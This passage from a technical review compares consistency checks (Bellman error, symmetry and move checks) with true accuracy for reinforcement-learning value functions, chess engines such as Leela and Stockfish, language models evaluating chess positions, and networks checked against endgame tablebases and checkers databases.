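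Whether small mismatches add up like this depends on their signs. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that when mismatches have random signs and little correlation, their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Sixty mismatches of 0.02 would then typically add up to about 0.15. A systematic bias makes the total grow in proportion to the number of steps. In one of the paper's examples, a system pulls all its estimates towards zero in a task where every step loses a point, so every mismatch has the same sign. A chess engine that moves its evaluations towards a draw when the end of the game is far off would accumulate error in a similar way.

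A count of violations can mislead in a different way if the mismatches are concentrated in one place. Suppose an engine evaluates the last 20 positions of a 60-move line correctly but overrates each of the first 40 by 1. The check finds a single violation, at the step between the two groups, although two-thirds of the evaluations are wrong.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, observed errors accumulating in an undiscounted task called combination lock, a chain of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the system one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The system loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, so the true values are easy to compute. The researchers compared a system trained on one-step mismatches with one trained on mismatches over 64 steps, using chains of 256 to 4,096 states. The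 two had similar mismatches with their own training targets, but the one-step system had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end of the chain. Larger networks and slower learning helped little.

This suggests comparing states that are further apart. In the chess example, a drift of 0.02 per move exceeds the 0.05 tolerance when the evaluator compares positions three moves apart. The same idea tightens the bound in discounted tasks. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the accumulation factor for learning over h steps at a time as 1/(1 − γʰ), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for one-step learning. At γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5.

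However, a longer comparison assumes good play at every step in between. If one player blunders, the true value changes, and the check fails even when the engine evaluated both positions correctly. Xu and colleagues found a corresponding problem in training. With clean data on combination lock, the value error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold as the chain went from 512 to 4,096 states, while 64-step learning stayed accurate. But when they replaced 0.2% of the later actions in each 64-step sequence with wrong ones, the 64-step estimates diverged. Their method extends a comparison through a recorded action only if the system rates that action at least as highly as several alternatives. This worked well, but it relies on the system's own rankings, so it is not an independent test.

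### When Bellman error is a usable proxy

Many later researchers accept the negative result. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) calls it "well known", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the argument about missing data. In the main reply, *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023), Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues argue that Bellman errors can select good systems if the evaluator estimates them accurately, the data cover the task well, and at least some candidates have low enough errors.

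Bellman error is hard to estimate accurately when chance is involved. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a player moves to a state worth +1 or one worth −1, and that the player collects the point on the following step. The value before the toss is 0. With correct values, every toss shows a mismatch of size 1 and the following step shows none, so the squared mismatches add up to 1. If the system wrongly assigns +0.5 and −0.5 to the two later states, both steps show a mismatch of size 0.5 and the squares add up to only 0.5, so the wrong values look better than the right ones when the error is measured on single transitions.

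Zitovsky and colleagues deal with this by training a second model to predict the average of r + γQ(x′) and comparing Q(x) with the prediction. Their method did well on tasks ranging from healthcare problems to Atari games, including some where rival methods did no better than chance. As the Bellman error fell, the rewards from the candidates' policies clustered more tightly around the best possible result.

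Better estimation does not answer Fujimoto and colleagues' objection, however, because their simulated tasks had no randomness and they could compute the Bellman error exactly. The conditions on coverage and size matter more here, and they are hard to meet. Zitovsky and colleagues show that if every state-action pair makes up at least a share ψ of the data, the root-mean-square value error is at most the root-mean-square Bellman error divided by (1 − γ)√ψ. With ψ = 1/10,000 and γ = 0.99, the bound still allows a value error of 100 when the Bellman error is only 0.01.

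More recent methods avoid squaring the mismatches. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply each mismatch by a candidate's own estimates and average the products, so that chance fluctuations tend to cancel. They tested this on versions of the Hopper robot with altered gravity and noise, where they could estimate true values by simulation. Most of the selection methods they compared did better as more of the data came from the target policy.

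van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply a candidate's mismatches by the difference between its estimates and those of another candidate. If the other candidate happens to be correct, this difference is exactly the first candidate's value error. With on-policy data, choosing the lowest score under this ideal weighting gives a value error within a factor of √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) of the best candidate's, which is about 14 at γ = 0.99. For off-policy data, the unweighted version of the method needs a further condition that can fail.

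On the main Hopper tests, the value functions that van der Laan and colleagues' method selected misjudged a policy's total reward by 1.78 on average, compared with 6.75 for those with the lowest squared one-step mismatch. With poor data coverage, the average errors were 5.26 and 12.02. On a second benchmark with four simulated robots, they were 0.599 and 0.733 of the range between the worst and best policies. That is an improvement, but an error of 60% of the range is still too large for most purposes. Part of it may come from a lack of accurate candidates. All these methods choose from an existing set, so they can find the best value function available without showing that it is good.

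The mismatches can also be used for repair. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to correct systematic mismatches among states with the same predicted value. The correction can remove a uniform bias like Q = v + 1, but it cannot separate two states to which the system wrongly assigns the same value.

One might train a second model to flag individual wrong estimates. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) points out that if this model learns from one-step comparisons, it learns the Bellman error rather than the value error. Even a perfect prediction of the Bellman error in a state does not determine the value error there, which also depends on the mismatches in all the states that follow.

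## What consistency checks find in chess engines and language models

Researchers could compute the true value of every state in the simulated robot tasks, but nobody can do this for most chess positions. Researchers who run consistency checks on chess engines therefore compare the violations with a weaker reference, such as the engine's playing strength or another engine's evaluations.

### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

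Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on Leela, which rates each position from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins):

- The board symmetry check compares a position without pawns or castling rights with its rotated and reflected copies.
- The colour mirroring check gives White's set-up to Black and Black's to White, and swaps the player to move. It works in any position.
- The forced move check compares the evaluations before and after a player's only legal move.
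- The recommended move check does the same for the move that the engine itself rates highest.

In each case the two evaluations should match, once both are expressed from the same player's point of view.

The researchers tested board symmetry on 200,000 pawnless positions that they generated at random. They ran the other checks on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, all with at least ten pieces. Leela examined 400 search nodes per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table gives the share of tests in which the gap exceeded each tolerance.

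| Check | Gap above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | <0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a gap of 0.25 means a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the chance of winning. Such gaps are rare, but 0.6% of 200,000 positions is still about 1,200. (Board symmetry had more chances to fail than the other checks, since each position has seven copies.)

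An engine can violate the recommended move check even when both evaluations are correct, because the move itself can be a mistake. In a drawn position, for example, an engine could correctly give 0, recommend a losing move, and then correctly report a loss. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move was a blunder that gave White a chance to mate.

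Small gaps in the two move checks may not be mistakes, because Leela's evaluation is a prediction and can reasonably change when the search starts one move later. Fluri and colleagues expect changes of about 1/N when N moves remain (counting each player's turn as one), and they do not treat gaps that small as failures. This explanation does not apply to the symmetry and mirroring checks, since rotating or mirroring the board adds no information.

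Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues' evolutionary search for board symmetry failures started from random positions, kept those with the largest gaps under a 180° rotation, and altered them over 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, gaps above 0.25 appeared in 0.4% of positions under random sampling and in 0.9% to 1.2% across three runs of the search. Gaps above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% under random sampling and in 0.08% to 0.2% under the search. One run also found a gap above 1, which random sampling at that strength never did. But the search found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling, around 9% compared with 15%. The search is therefore useful for showing that severe failures exist, but not for estimating how common they are.

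### More search, fewer violations

Search nodes offer a simple way to make the same engine stronger or weaker. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended move check at seven settings, five of which appear here:

| Search nodes | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
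| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

From 100 nodes upwards, each doubling of the search removes about 40% of the gaps above 0.1, but only about a quarter of those above 0.05. The violation rate ranks the settings correctly by strength at each of these tolerances. This is encouraging for ranking and resembles the result for robots, where Bellman error did fairly well at ranking functions trained by the same method.

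Part of the decline may have little to do with accuracy, however. The searches before and after a recommended move examine many of the same positions, and a longer search probably devotes a larger share of its effort to the recommended line. The two evaluations then rely on the same evidence and share its errors. This overlap would also help explain why forced moves produce so few violations. When only one move is legal, nearly all of the search before the move analyzes the position after it.

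Playing strength is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. An engine that overrated White by 0.3 in every position would choose the same moves as one without this bias, so it would win just as many games. It would also pass every check on the list except colour mirroring.

### Engines of equal strength

To compare different designs, Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One evaluates positions with a small neural network, and the other, the "classical" version, uses a formula written by human experts. The researchers played each version against Leela in matches of at least 1,000 games, adjusting Stockfish's search until the two sides scored about equally. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes and the classical version about 4.1 million. They later ran the classical version at 81,000 nodes, where it is much weaker. The table shows the share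 of gaps above 0.1.

| Check | Leela | Stockfish, neural | Stockfish, classical | Classical at 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 6.1% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 15.8% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 15.4% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.07% | 15.3% | 7.9% | 14.8% |

The first three engines are equally strong, but their violation rates differ widely. With a tolerance of 0.05, colour mirroring produced violations in 0.4% of positions for Leela and 25.0% for the neural Stockfish. Board symmetry produced violations in about 20% of positions for Leela and 7.5% for Stockfish.

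Some of this comes from how the engines' evaluations are scaled. Stockfish reports centipawns, which the researchers converted to chances of winning, drawing and losing and then to Leela's scale. Leela gives exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish's conversion gives 1 as soon as a win is likely enough. Stockfish's converted evaluations are therefore more spread out, and the same uncertainty about a position can produce a larger gap. The conversion can also hide gaps, because a position and its rotated copy both get 1 if Stockfish rates them as certain wins, even if their centipawn scores differ. Many random positions without pawns may be one-sided enough for this to happen, which could explain Stockfish's low failure rate on board symmetry.

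The scales cannot easily explain the difference between each engine's own violation rates, though. On the same 400,000 positions and at a tolerance of 0.05, Leela violated the recommended move check about 50 times as often as the mirroring check, while Stockfish's two rates were almost equal. The likely reason is that Leela's network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its colour-mirrored copy are nearly identical inputs. If so, any error in evaluating one would also appear in the other, and Leela's 0.4% violation rate on the mirroring check would result from the input format and be very weak evidence of accuracy.

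Comparing the two versions of Stockfish at 81,000 nodes avoids most of the scale problem. Fluri and colleagues say that the neural version would win a large majority of games between them. But the two had almost the same violation rate on colour mirroring, and the weaker version did slightly better on recommended moves. The stronger version did better on board symmetry and forced moves. So a check that orders several settings of one engine correctly may fail to distinguish a strong engine from a weak one, and an evaluator could not have told from the violation rates alone which of the four checks to trust.

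### The dispute over Stockfish

Software testers have examined Stockfish in more detail. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, ran similar checks on more than 40,000 positions and found a considerable number of violations of every rule. They also added a rule that replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, must not make the evaluation worse. (This is not quite sound, since a queen can leave the opponent without a legal move where a rook would not, which makes the game a draw.)

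Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, first reproduced these results. They counted a pair as a violation only if the gap between its two scores exceeded both a set number of centipawns and a set fraction of the scores' combined size. For colour mirroring, the violation rate was 31% with the strictest limits (10 centipawns and 0.05) and 10% with the loosest (100 centipawns and 0.5).

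Martin and colleagues then questioned two choices behind these numbers. Méndez and colleagues had limited Stockfish to a search depth of 10, meaning five moves by each player, and had included random positions, endgames and checkmate puzzles. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, who all considered depth 10 too shallow for any purpose. Some of them use a depth of 30 for serious work.

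Searching the original positions more deeply, to depth 15 or 20, raised the violation rate for colour mirroring by about 7 percentage points on average, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Using only positions from real games at depth 10 left the average rate about the same, although fewer of the gaps were large. Combining real-game positions with deeper search lowered the rate by about 8 points. On 21,000 further positions from the chess site Lichess, the left–right reflection check at depth 20 found violations in 3.4% of cases, averaged over all the limits, and almost none above 30 centipawns.

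Whether a pair fails can depend on the exact search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but in the colour-mirrored copy it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns. At depths 19 and 21 the two evaluations agreed within medium limits. The researchers also let Stockfish analyse 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the violations stopped beyond some depth. This shows that the evaluations of the copies converge, though possibly on a wrong value.

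To find the cause, Martin and colleagues traced the search through Stockfish's code. The engine examines legal moves one after another and skips lines that cannot improve on what it has already found, so the lines it skips depend on the order of the moves. Reflecting the board changes the order in which the code lists the moves, which changes the search. When the researchers forced the same order on the original and reflected positions, the gap disappeared in 95% of the random positions that had shown one at depth 10, and in 64% of those from Lichess.

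They conclude that the violations are "a feature, not a bug", and that these checks are not yet an effective way to find real faults in Stockfish. A patch would slow the engine down without making it play better. This is a reasonable answer for Stockfish's maintainers, who want to know whether the code needs fixing. But someone who relies on an evaluation wants to know whether it is right, and two different numbers cannot both be the value of the same position, whatever caused the gap. The two studies do not conflict on this point.

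Move order also explains less at the depths that players use. At depth 20, matching the move order removed only 10% of the gaps in random positions and 5% in Lichess positions. If we also count gaps that ended up below 0.4, move order accounted for about half. The median gap fell with depth, but the average rose slightly because a few very large gaps remained. In more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. In a sample of the cases that move order could not explain, the scores tended to be lopsided already. If Stockfish correctly scores White as winning on both boards, missing the mate on one of them doesn't make it wrong about the result. Large gaps in centipawns can therefore overstate how often an engine is wrong about who wins.

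For validation, the most useful implication of this work is that changing the move order exposes evaluations the search has not yet settled, but not errors that persist in every order.

### Planted faults in a chess program

Another way to test a check is to put known faults into an engine's code. Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020), in *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, did this with an open-source engine, and their relations exposed 71% of the faults. The relations also caught some errors that perft, the standard test, had missed. Perft counts every legal sequence of moves up to a given length and compares the total with a known figure.

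A detection rate of 71% is close to the two-thirds that an automatic method achieved in the experiment on ordinary software that Segura and colleagues describe. But we can learn little from it about evaluations. According to Martin and colleagues, the aim was to detect illegal moves, so the planted faults concerned whether the program follows the rules of chess. A program can follow every rule and still judge positions badly. The rate also can't be converted into a share of wrong answers, because it is a percentage of faults, and a single fault may corrupt a handful of positions or millions.

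### Six language models

Language models are much weaker at chess than Stockfish, so an evaluator can use Stockfish to grade them. In a study revised in 2026, Hu and colleagues gave chess positions as text to six models from late 2025 and asked for evaluations in centipawns. They paired positions with their left–right mirror images, colour-mirrored versions, 180° rotations (for pawnless positions only), English descriptions, or positions one move away, using 500 pairs of each kind. They measured accuracy by the average distance from Stockfish's evaluations, and stability by the average gap between the two evaluations in a pair. The results below give centipawns in the first three columns, where lower is better.

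| Model | Distance from Stockfish | Average gap, without rotation | Average gap under rotation (pairs counted) | Rotated pairs within 300 centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 627 (48) | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 2,531 (366) | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 726 (87) | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 997 (32) | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 855 (50) | 3.6% |
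| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 1,047 (104) | 10.6% |

Without rotation, stability and accuracy rank the six models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching this closely (identical, or with one pair of neighbours swapped). This is some of the best evidence from chess that consistency can rank different systems.

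The agreement between stability and accuracy is weaker than it looks, though. For pairs one move apart, which make up a quarter of the stability score, the researchers compared the change in the model's evaluation with the change in Stockfish's. That quarter therefore depends on the same reference as the accuracy measure. Leaving it out changes the ranking only at the bottom, where Gemini and Grok become practically tied. A more serious problem is that both measures are average distances in centipawns. A model that tends to give extreme scores will usually have large gaps between its own answers and also be far from Stockfish, so the two measures may agree partly for that reason.

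Counting inconsistent pairs reduces this problem. On colour mirroring, left–right mirroring and English descriptions, the share of pairs with a gap above 300 centipawns was between 13% and 17% for the four most accurate models and about 40% for the other two. The checks separate these two groups here, but they do not reliably rank the top four. Among those, GPT-5.1 dropped from first to last, and the order changed when the researchers varied the 300-centipawn limit.

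All six models failed the rotation test, but the averages largely concealed this. A pair entered the average only if both answers were ordinary scores of at most 10,000 centipawns in absolute value. GPT-5.1 gave such scores in 366 pairs, and in 352 of those pairs the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns, so its average includes most of its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a much lower average, but it comes from only 48 pairs. In 274 of the others, at least one answer was a score that should indicate a forced mate, and in 178 the model gave no evaluation for at least one of the boards. The six models gave no evaluation for 1,367 rotated positions in total, usually because they wrongly declared the position illegal. In 818 cases, the model reported that one side had more than one king.

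The share of consistent pairs out of all 500 is a fairer measure, but it doesn't rank the models by accuracy either. Grok, the least accurate model, had the highest share. Every share was below 11%, so the test was too hard to show much about which model was better.

One colour-mirrored pair shows that consistency and accuracy can diverge. Stockfish gave −447 centipawns for the original and +425 for the copy, both from White's perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −450 for both, which violated the rule even though its first answer was within 3 centipawns of Stockfish's. DeepSeek Chat answered −150 and +150, which satisfied the rule exactly, but both answers were wrong by about 300 centipawns if Stockfish was right.

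Stockfish is not always right. Hu and colleagues searched to depth 10 for most positions, the same depth that Martin and colleagues criticised, and to depth 12 for a separate set of positions with one legal move. In one of those, Stockfish gave −637 centipawns at depth 12 but found a forced mate for Black at depth 18. Two of the models had answered −30,000, which claims a forced mate, so they look badly wrong at depth 12 even though the deeper search shows they were right. Mistakes like this probably matter little for ranking models that are hundreds of centipawns away from Stockfish on average. They would matter a great deal in a test of an engine as strong as Stockfish. The real errors of such an engine can be counted only in positions that an endgame tablebase or a solved game covers.

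## Endgame tablebases and solved games as ground truth

An endgame tablebase gives the true result of every position it covers, so researchers can use one to count an engine's mistakes exactly. They have done this for Leela and Stockfish, but mostly in positions with three to five pieces, which are much simpler than the positions in which other researchers have counted consistency violations.

### Building a table backwards

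A program builds the table for one set of pieces at a time, such as king and rook against king. It works backwards from finished games, an approach that Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) outline in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. The steps are:

1. List every legal position with those pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each checkmate as a loss for the player to move.
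3. Mark a position as a win if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as a loss if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full pass marks nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

The last step is valid because neither side can force a win from an unmarked position. The player to move has no move to a position that is lost for the opponent, or step 3 would have marked the current position as a win. The player also has at least one move to another unmarked position, or step 4 would have marked the current position as a loss. The exception is stalemate, where the player has no legal move and the game is drawn at once. Otherwise, both sides can avoid losing by continuing to move to unmarked positions.

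A capture or promotion leads to a position in a different table, because a capture leaves fewer pieces and a promotion turns a pawn into another piece. The builder therefore has to finish the smaller and pawnless tables first. The team behind Chinook, the program that solved checkers, built its databases the same way. *Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data* (Wang, 2023) describes how they started with one piece on the board and worked up to ten, which took 15 years and produced results for about 39 trillion positions.

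To save space, a builder can store one position for each group of rotated and reflected copies and use it to look up the others. Such a table always passes the rotation check, even if its entries are wrong.

### How far the tables reach

Complete seven-piece tables have been free to use since revoof announced them on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In February 2026 the site added partial eight-piece tables, which take up 63 TiB according to Lichess' *Op1* announcement. They cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* explains that these positions take less computation to solve because a blocked pawn can get free only by capturing, and the seven-piece tables already contain the result of the capture.

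The new tables don't help with the rotation check, which needs positions without pawns. The eight-piece positions that Fluri and colleagues used are in the unfinished part of the tables, which is the hardest to compute. In the forum post *Tablebase suggestion*, syzygy (2026), one of the builders of the seven-piece tables, writes that the largest pawnless tables would need about 37 terabytes of memory with the usual approach. Syzygy also estimates that the full eight-piece set would take up 1 to 2 petabytes. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Koistinen (2026) estimated that White's wins alone would take about three years to compute, and syzygy replied that the assumed speed was far too optimistic.

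Anyone who uses a table as ground truth also has to know which rules it assumes. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports an eight-piece position that White wins in 584 moves. In a real game, either player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Black may be able to claim a draw before White wins. An engine that accounts for this rule could correctly evaluate such a position as a draw, but checking it against a table that ignores the rule would show an error.

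### Errors in the tables

Tablebases have contained errors, and Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* collects the known cases. One generator missed immediate checkmates in endings where no forced win takes longer than one move. Because larger tables rely on smaller ones, the bug spread to seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before someone noticed it. Other errors came from compilers, faulty memory, disks and programs that misread a correct file.

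Tablebase builders run a consistency check on each finished table, comparing every position with its successors. If the table lists distances to mate and the checking program applies the rules of chess correctly, a table that passes at every position must be right. Without the distances, a table that marked every position with only the two kings as a win for White would also pass, although all of these positions are draws. The widely used Nalimov tables list distances to mate, but their checker shared 80% of its code with the generator, so a mistake about the rules in the shared code could have affected both. A checker can also miss errors if it doesn't use the tables for the endings that captures lead to.

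Recomputing the tables independently gives better protection. The Chinook team compared its checkers databases with a separate project's and found errors in both. For chess, two independently written sets of tables gave the same number of mutual zugzwangs (positions where whoever has to move is worse off for it) for every ending with up to five pieces. File signatures then show whether a correct table has been damaged in storage or copying.

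The strongest evidence is Hurd's machine-checked proof for four-piece endings without pawns. Hurd wrote the rules of chess, apart from pawns and castling, as about 60 logical definitions in a proof assistant. Starting from the checkmates, the program proved that each set of positions at a given distance from mate followed from the previous set. The results agreed with Nalimov's. Larger tables have no such proof, but their remaining errors are probably far too rare to affect the comparisons below.

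### Leela's mistakes

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with endgame tablebases. They defined a mistake as a move that changes the game-theoretic value, by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct. They left out lost positions, and positions where every legal move leads to the same result, because no mistake is possible there.

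They tested all the remaining positions in three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings. Haque's thesis of the same title (2021) added a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. It used a random 1% sample of that ending, which left 830,716 usable positions. The table shows the share of positions in which Leela made a mistake. The raw network plays the move it rates as most promising, without looking ahead.

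| Pieces | Raw network | 400 search nodes | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.009% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.23% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

Searching 1,600 nodes, Leela made only 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. Training mattered even more than search. An early network, saved after 60 updates from random play, made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.39% with 1,600 nodes. Even with search, it was less accurate than the fully trained network was without search.

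When the search increased from 400 to 1,600 nodes, mistakes fell to an eighth in the four-piece endings and to a third in the five-piece ending. Over the same range, Leela's violations of the recommended move check fell to about two-fifths in Fluri and colleagues' middlegame positions, at a tolerance of 0.1. The search settings therefore rank in the same order on both measures, although the measures come from different versions of Leela and different kinds of position.

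Piece count only partly explains why the mistake rates in the table rise with each extra piece. Among the four-piece endings, the raw network's mistake rate ranged from 0.01% with a rook on each side to 0.44% with a pawn on each side. The five-piece row comes from a single ending, which Haque chose partly because it is difficult for people. Nobody can confidently extend this trend to eight pieces, let alone to a middlegame.

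### Stockfish and the choice of ending

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on 17 endings, mostly without search. In the five-piece endings, Black had a pawn and White had two stronger pieces. Pooling their counts gives these mistake rates:

| Pieces | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Four | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Five | 1.6% | 1.7% |

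Here the rates grow much less from four pieces to five than they did in Haque's thesis. (The levels in the two studies are not comparable, because Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850 and chose different endings. The rating limit may also have made Stockfish play some weaker moves on purpose.)

The type of ending affected the engines' mistake rates more than the number of pieces did. In drawn positions, Stockfish made mistakes 7.5% of the time with a bishop and knight against a pawn, and 0.08% of the time with a queen and bishop against a pawn. Stockfish was more accurate than Leela in the three-piece endings and most of the five-piece ones, while Leela was more accurate in most of the four-piece ones. A search of 400 nodes, tested on four sets of won or drawn positions from three of the four-piece endings, considerably reduced both engines' mistakes.

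This means there is no single accuracy ranking of the engines for violation rates to match, so a fair test has to measure violations and mistakes in the same ending.

### Wrong moves and wrong evaluations

The mistake rates above are for moves, but the consistency checks on chess engines mostly compare evaluations. An engine can play the right move while evaluating the position incorrectly.

Leela's network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a separate value output, which evaluates the position. Without search, Leela chooses its move from the policy output alone, so the raw network's mistake rate doesn't directly measure the accuracy of its evaluations.

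Haque and colleagues give an example with a king and pawn on each side. White can win by advancing the pawn two squares, and the policy output ranks this move first. But the value output is only 0.11 after the winning move, compared with 0.15 after a king move that allows a draw. The true values are 1 and 0. The raw network therefore picks the right move but badly misjudges the position. When Leela searches, it relies more on the value output, and with 1,600 nodes it chooses the king move. It settles on the winning move only after about 2,700 nodes.

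In a five-piece example from Haque's thesis, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 nodes of its search, then chose drawing moves until it had searched about 80,000. An evaluator who compared searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes would have seen a drawing move each time, and might have taken this agreement as a sign that the search had settled on a correct answer.

The same can happen to evaluations. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Müller, Haque, Husna and colleagues, tested KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, on endgames that an exact solver can handle. In one position, the player to move had a single winning move. KataGo never found it, even with 200,000 nodes, and its estimated chance of winning stayed around 30–34% when the true figure was 100%. Comparing short and long searches would have shown little disagreement,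 because the longer ones repeated the error.

The talk also describes a consistency check that needs no solver. When programs of this type play against themselves, both Black and White win games. Perfect play from the same starting position always gives the same result, so some of those games must contain mistakes. But the check doesn't locate or count the mistakes.

### Checkers verdicts and their successors

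Wang's checkers thesis comes close to measuring violations and errors together. Wang trained neural networks to predict whether a position in the Chinook databases is a win, a draw or a loss. Wang then tried getting the verdict from a one-move search, which applies the network to every position the player can reach in one move and combines the answers by the rules for building a tablebase. For instance, if the network predicts that one of those positions is lost for the opponent, the search returns a win.

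If the network were right about a position and all its successors, the two verdicts would agree. A disagreement therefore proves that at least one of the network's verdicts is wrong, so the check is sound. Wang wanted to compress the databases, and the thesis doesn't treat the comparison as a consistency check. But it reports how often both methods, only one, or neither was right, which is enough to bound the violation rate.

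The two methods must disagree when exactly one is right. When both are wrong, they may agree or disagree because there are two possible wrong answers, so the table gives a range for violations. All seven networks were tested on the same 38 million positions, with four pieces against three.

| Training positions | Wrong verdicts | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pieces | 4.2% | 18.6–20.6% |
| Two to six pieces, then adapted to seven | 4.8% | 7.7–9.9% |
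| Two to five pieces, then adapted to seven | 5.1% | 6.5–9.0% |
| Seven pieces, with most of the network left random | 9.7% | 24.8–29.4% |
| Five pieces | 17.1% | 9.7–23.1% |
| Two to five pieces | 19.8% | 7.7–23.1% |
| Two to six pieces | 24.6% | 23.1–33.4% |

The most accurate network had at least 1.9 times as many violations as either of the next two, so ranking the three by violations alone would have put it last.

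In 88% of the disagreements where one method was right, the most accurate network had judged the position correctly and the search was wrong. Wang suggests that the search gives the network a different mix of positions from the one it trained on. This network had trained only on seven-piece positions, but every capture leads to a position with fewer pieces. The violations were real errors, but mostly in judging successor positions that were not in the accuracy test. The Bellman error can mislead in the same way, because a correct estimate can fail the check when the estimate for the next state is wrong.

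This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the check, because the error rates cover only the test positions, while the violations depend on their successors too. A proper validation would look up the successors' true results and include errors on them in the error rate.

Violations were a better guide to accuracy when the networks differed only in the amount of training data. On a test set with two to seven pieces, Wang compared a network trained on 202 million positions with three others trained on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth as many. In that order, their error rates were 4.5%, 4.9%, 6.7% and 9.2%, and their violation rates were 7.7–9.5%, 6.3–7.7%, 9.4–11.4% and 9.6–12.7%. Ranking the networks by violation rate probably puts the two most accurate in the wrong order, but the two less accurate networks clearly had more violations. Even so, the error rate doubled from the best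 network to the worst, while the violation rate rose by at most two-thirds.

The same counts give an upper bound on how many errors the check missed. For the network with the most data, at least 61% of the wrong verdicts came with a violation. For the network trained on two to five pieces and tested on seven without further training, the lower bound was only 22%.

### Valid moves from an incoherent map

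Consistency checks can also find problems that an accuracy test misses. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The models almost always proposed a turn that was possible on the real street map, so they appeared to have learned the city when tested one turn at a time.

The researchers then compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, exactly the same continuations must be possible after both routes. The models often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers and found streets that do not exist. The models also performed poorly when the researchers forced them to take detours.

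They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on a large number of artificially generated games passed the coherence tests almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did poorly. These tests concern whether moves are legal, so they don't show whether coherent models play well. But the legal moves are known, and a violation proves that the model is wrong about some continuation. As with Wang's most accurate network, the high violation rate is compatible with the low error rate because the check covers cases that are rare in the ordinary test.

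### The missing chess experiment

None of these studies measured violations and mistakes on the same chess positions. Fluri and colleagues used positions with too many pieces for the complete tables. Haque and colleagues had the true results, but they tested only one position from each set of rotated and reflected copies. They list an analysis of symmetric positions as future work.

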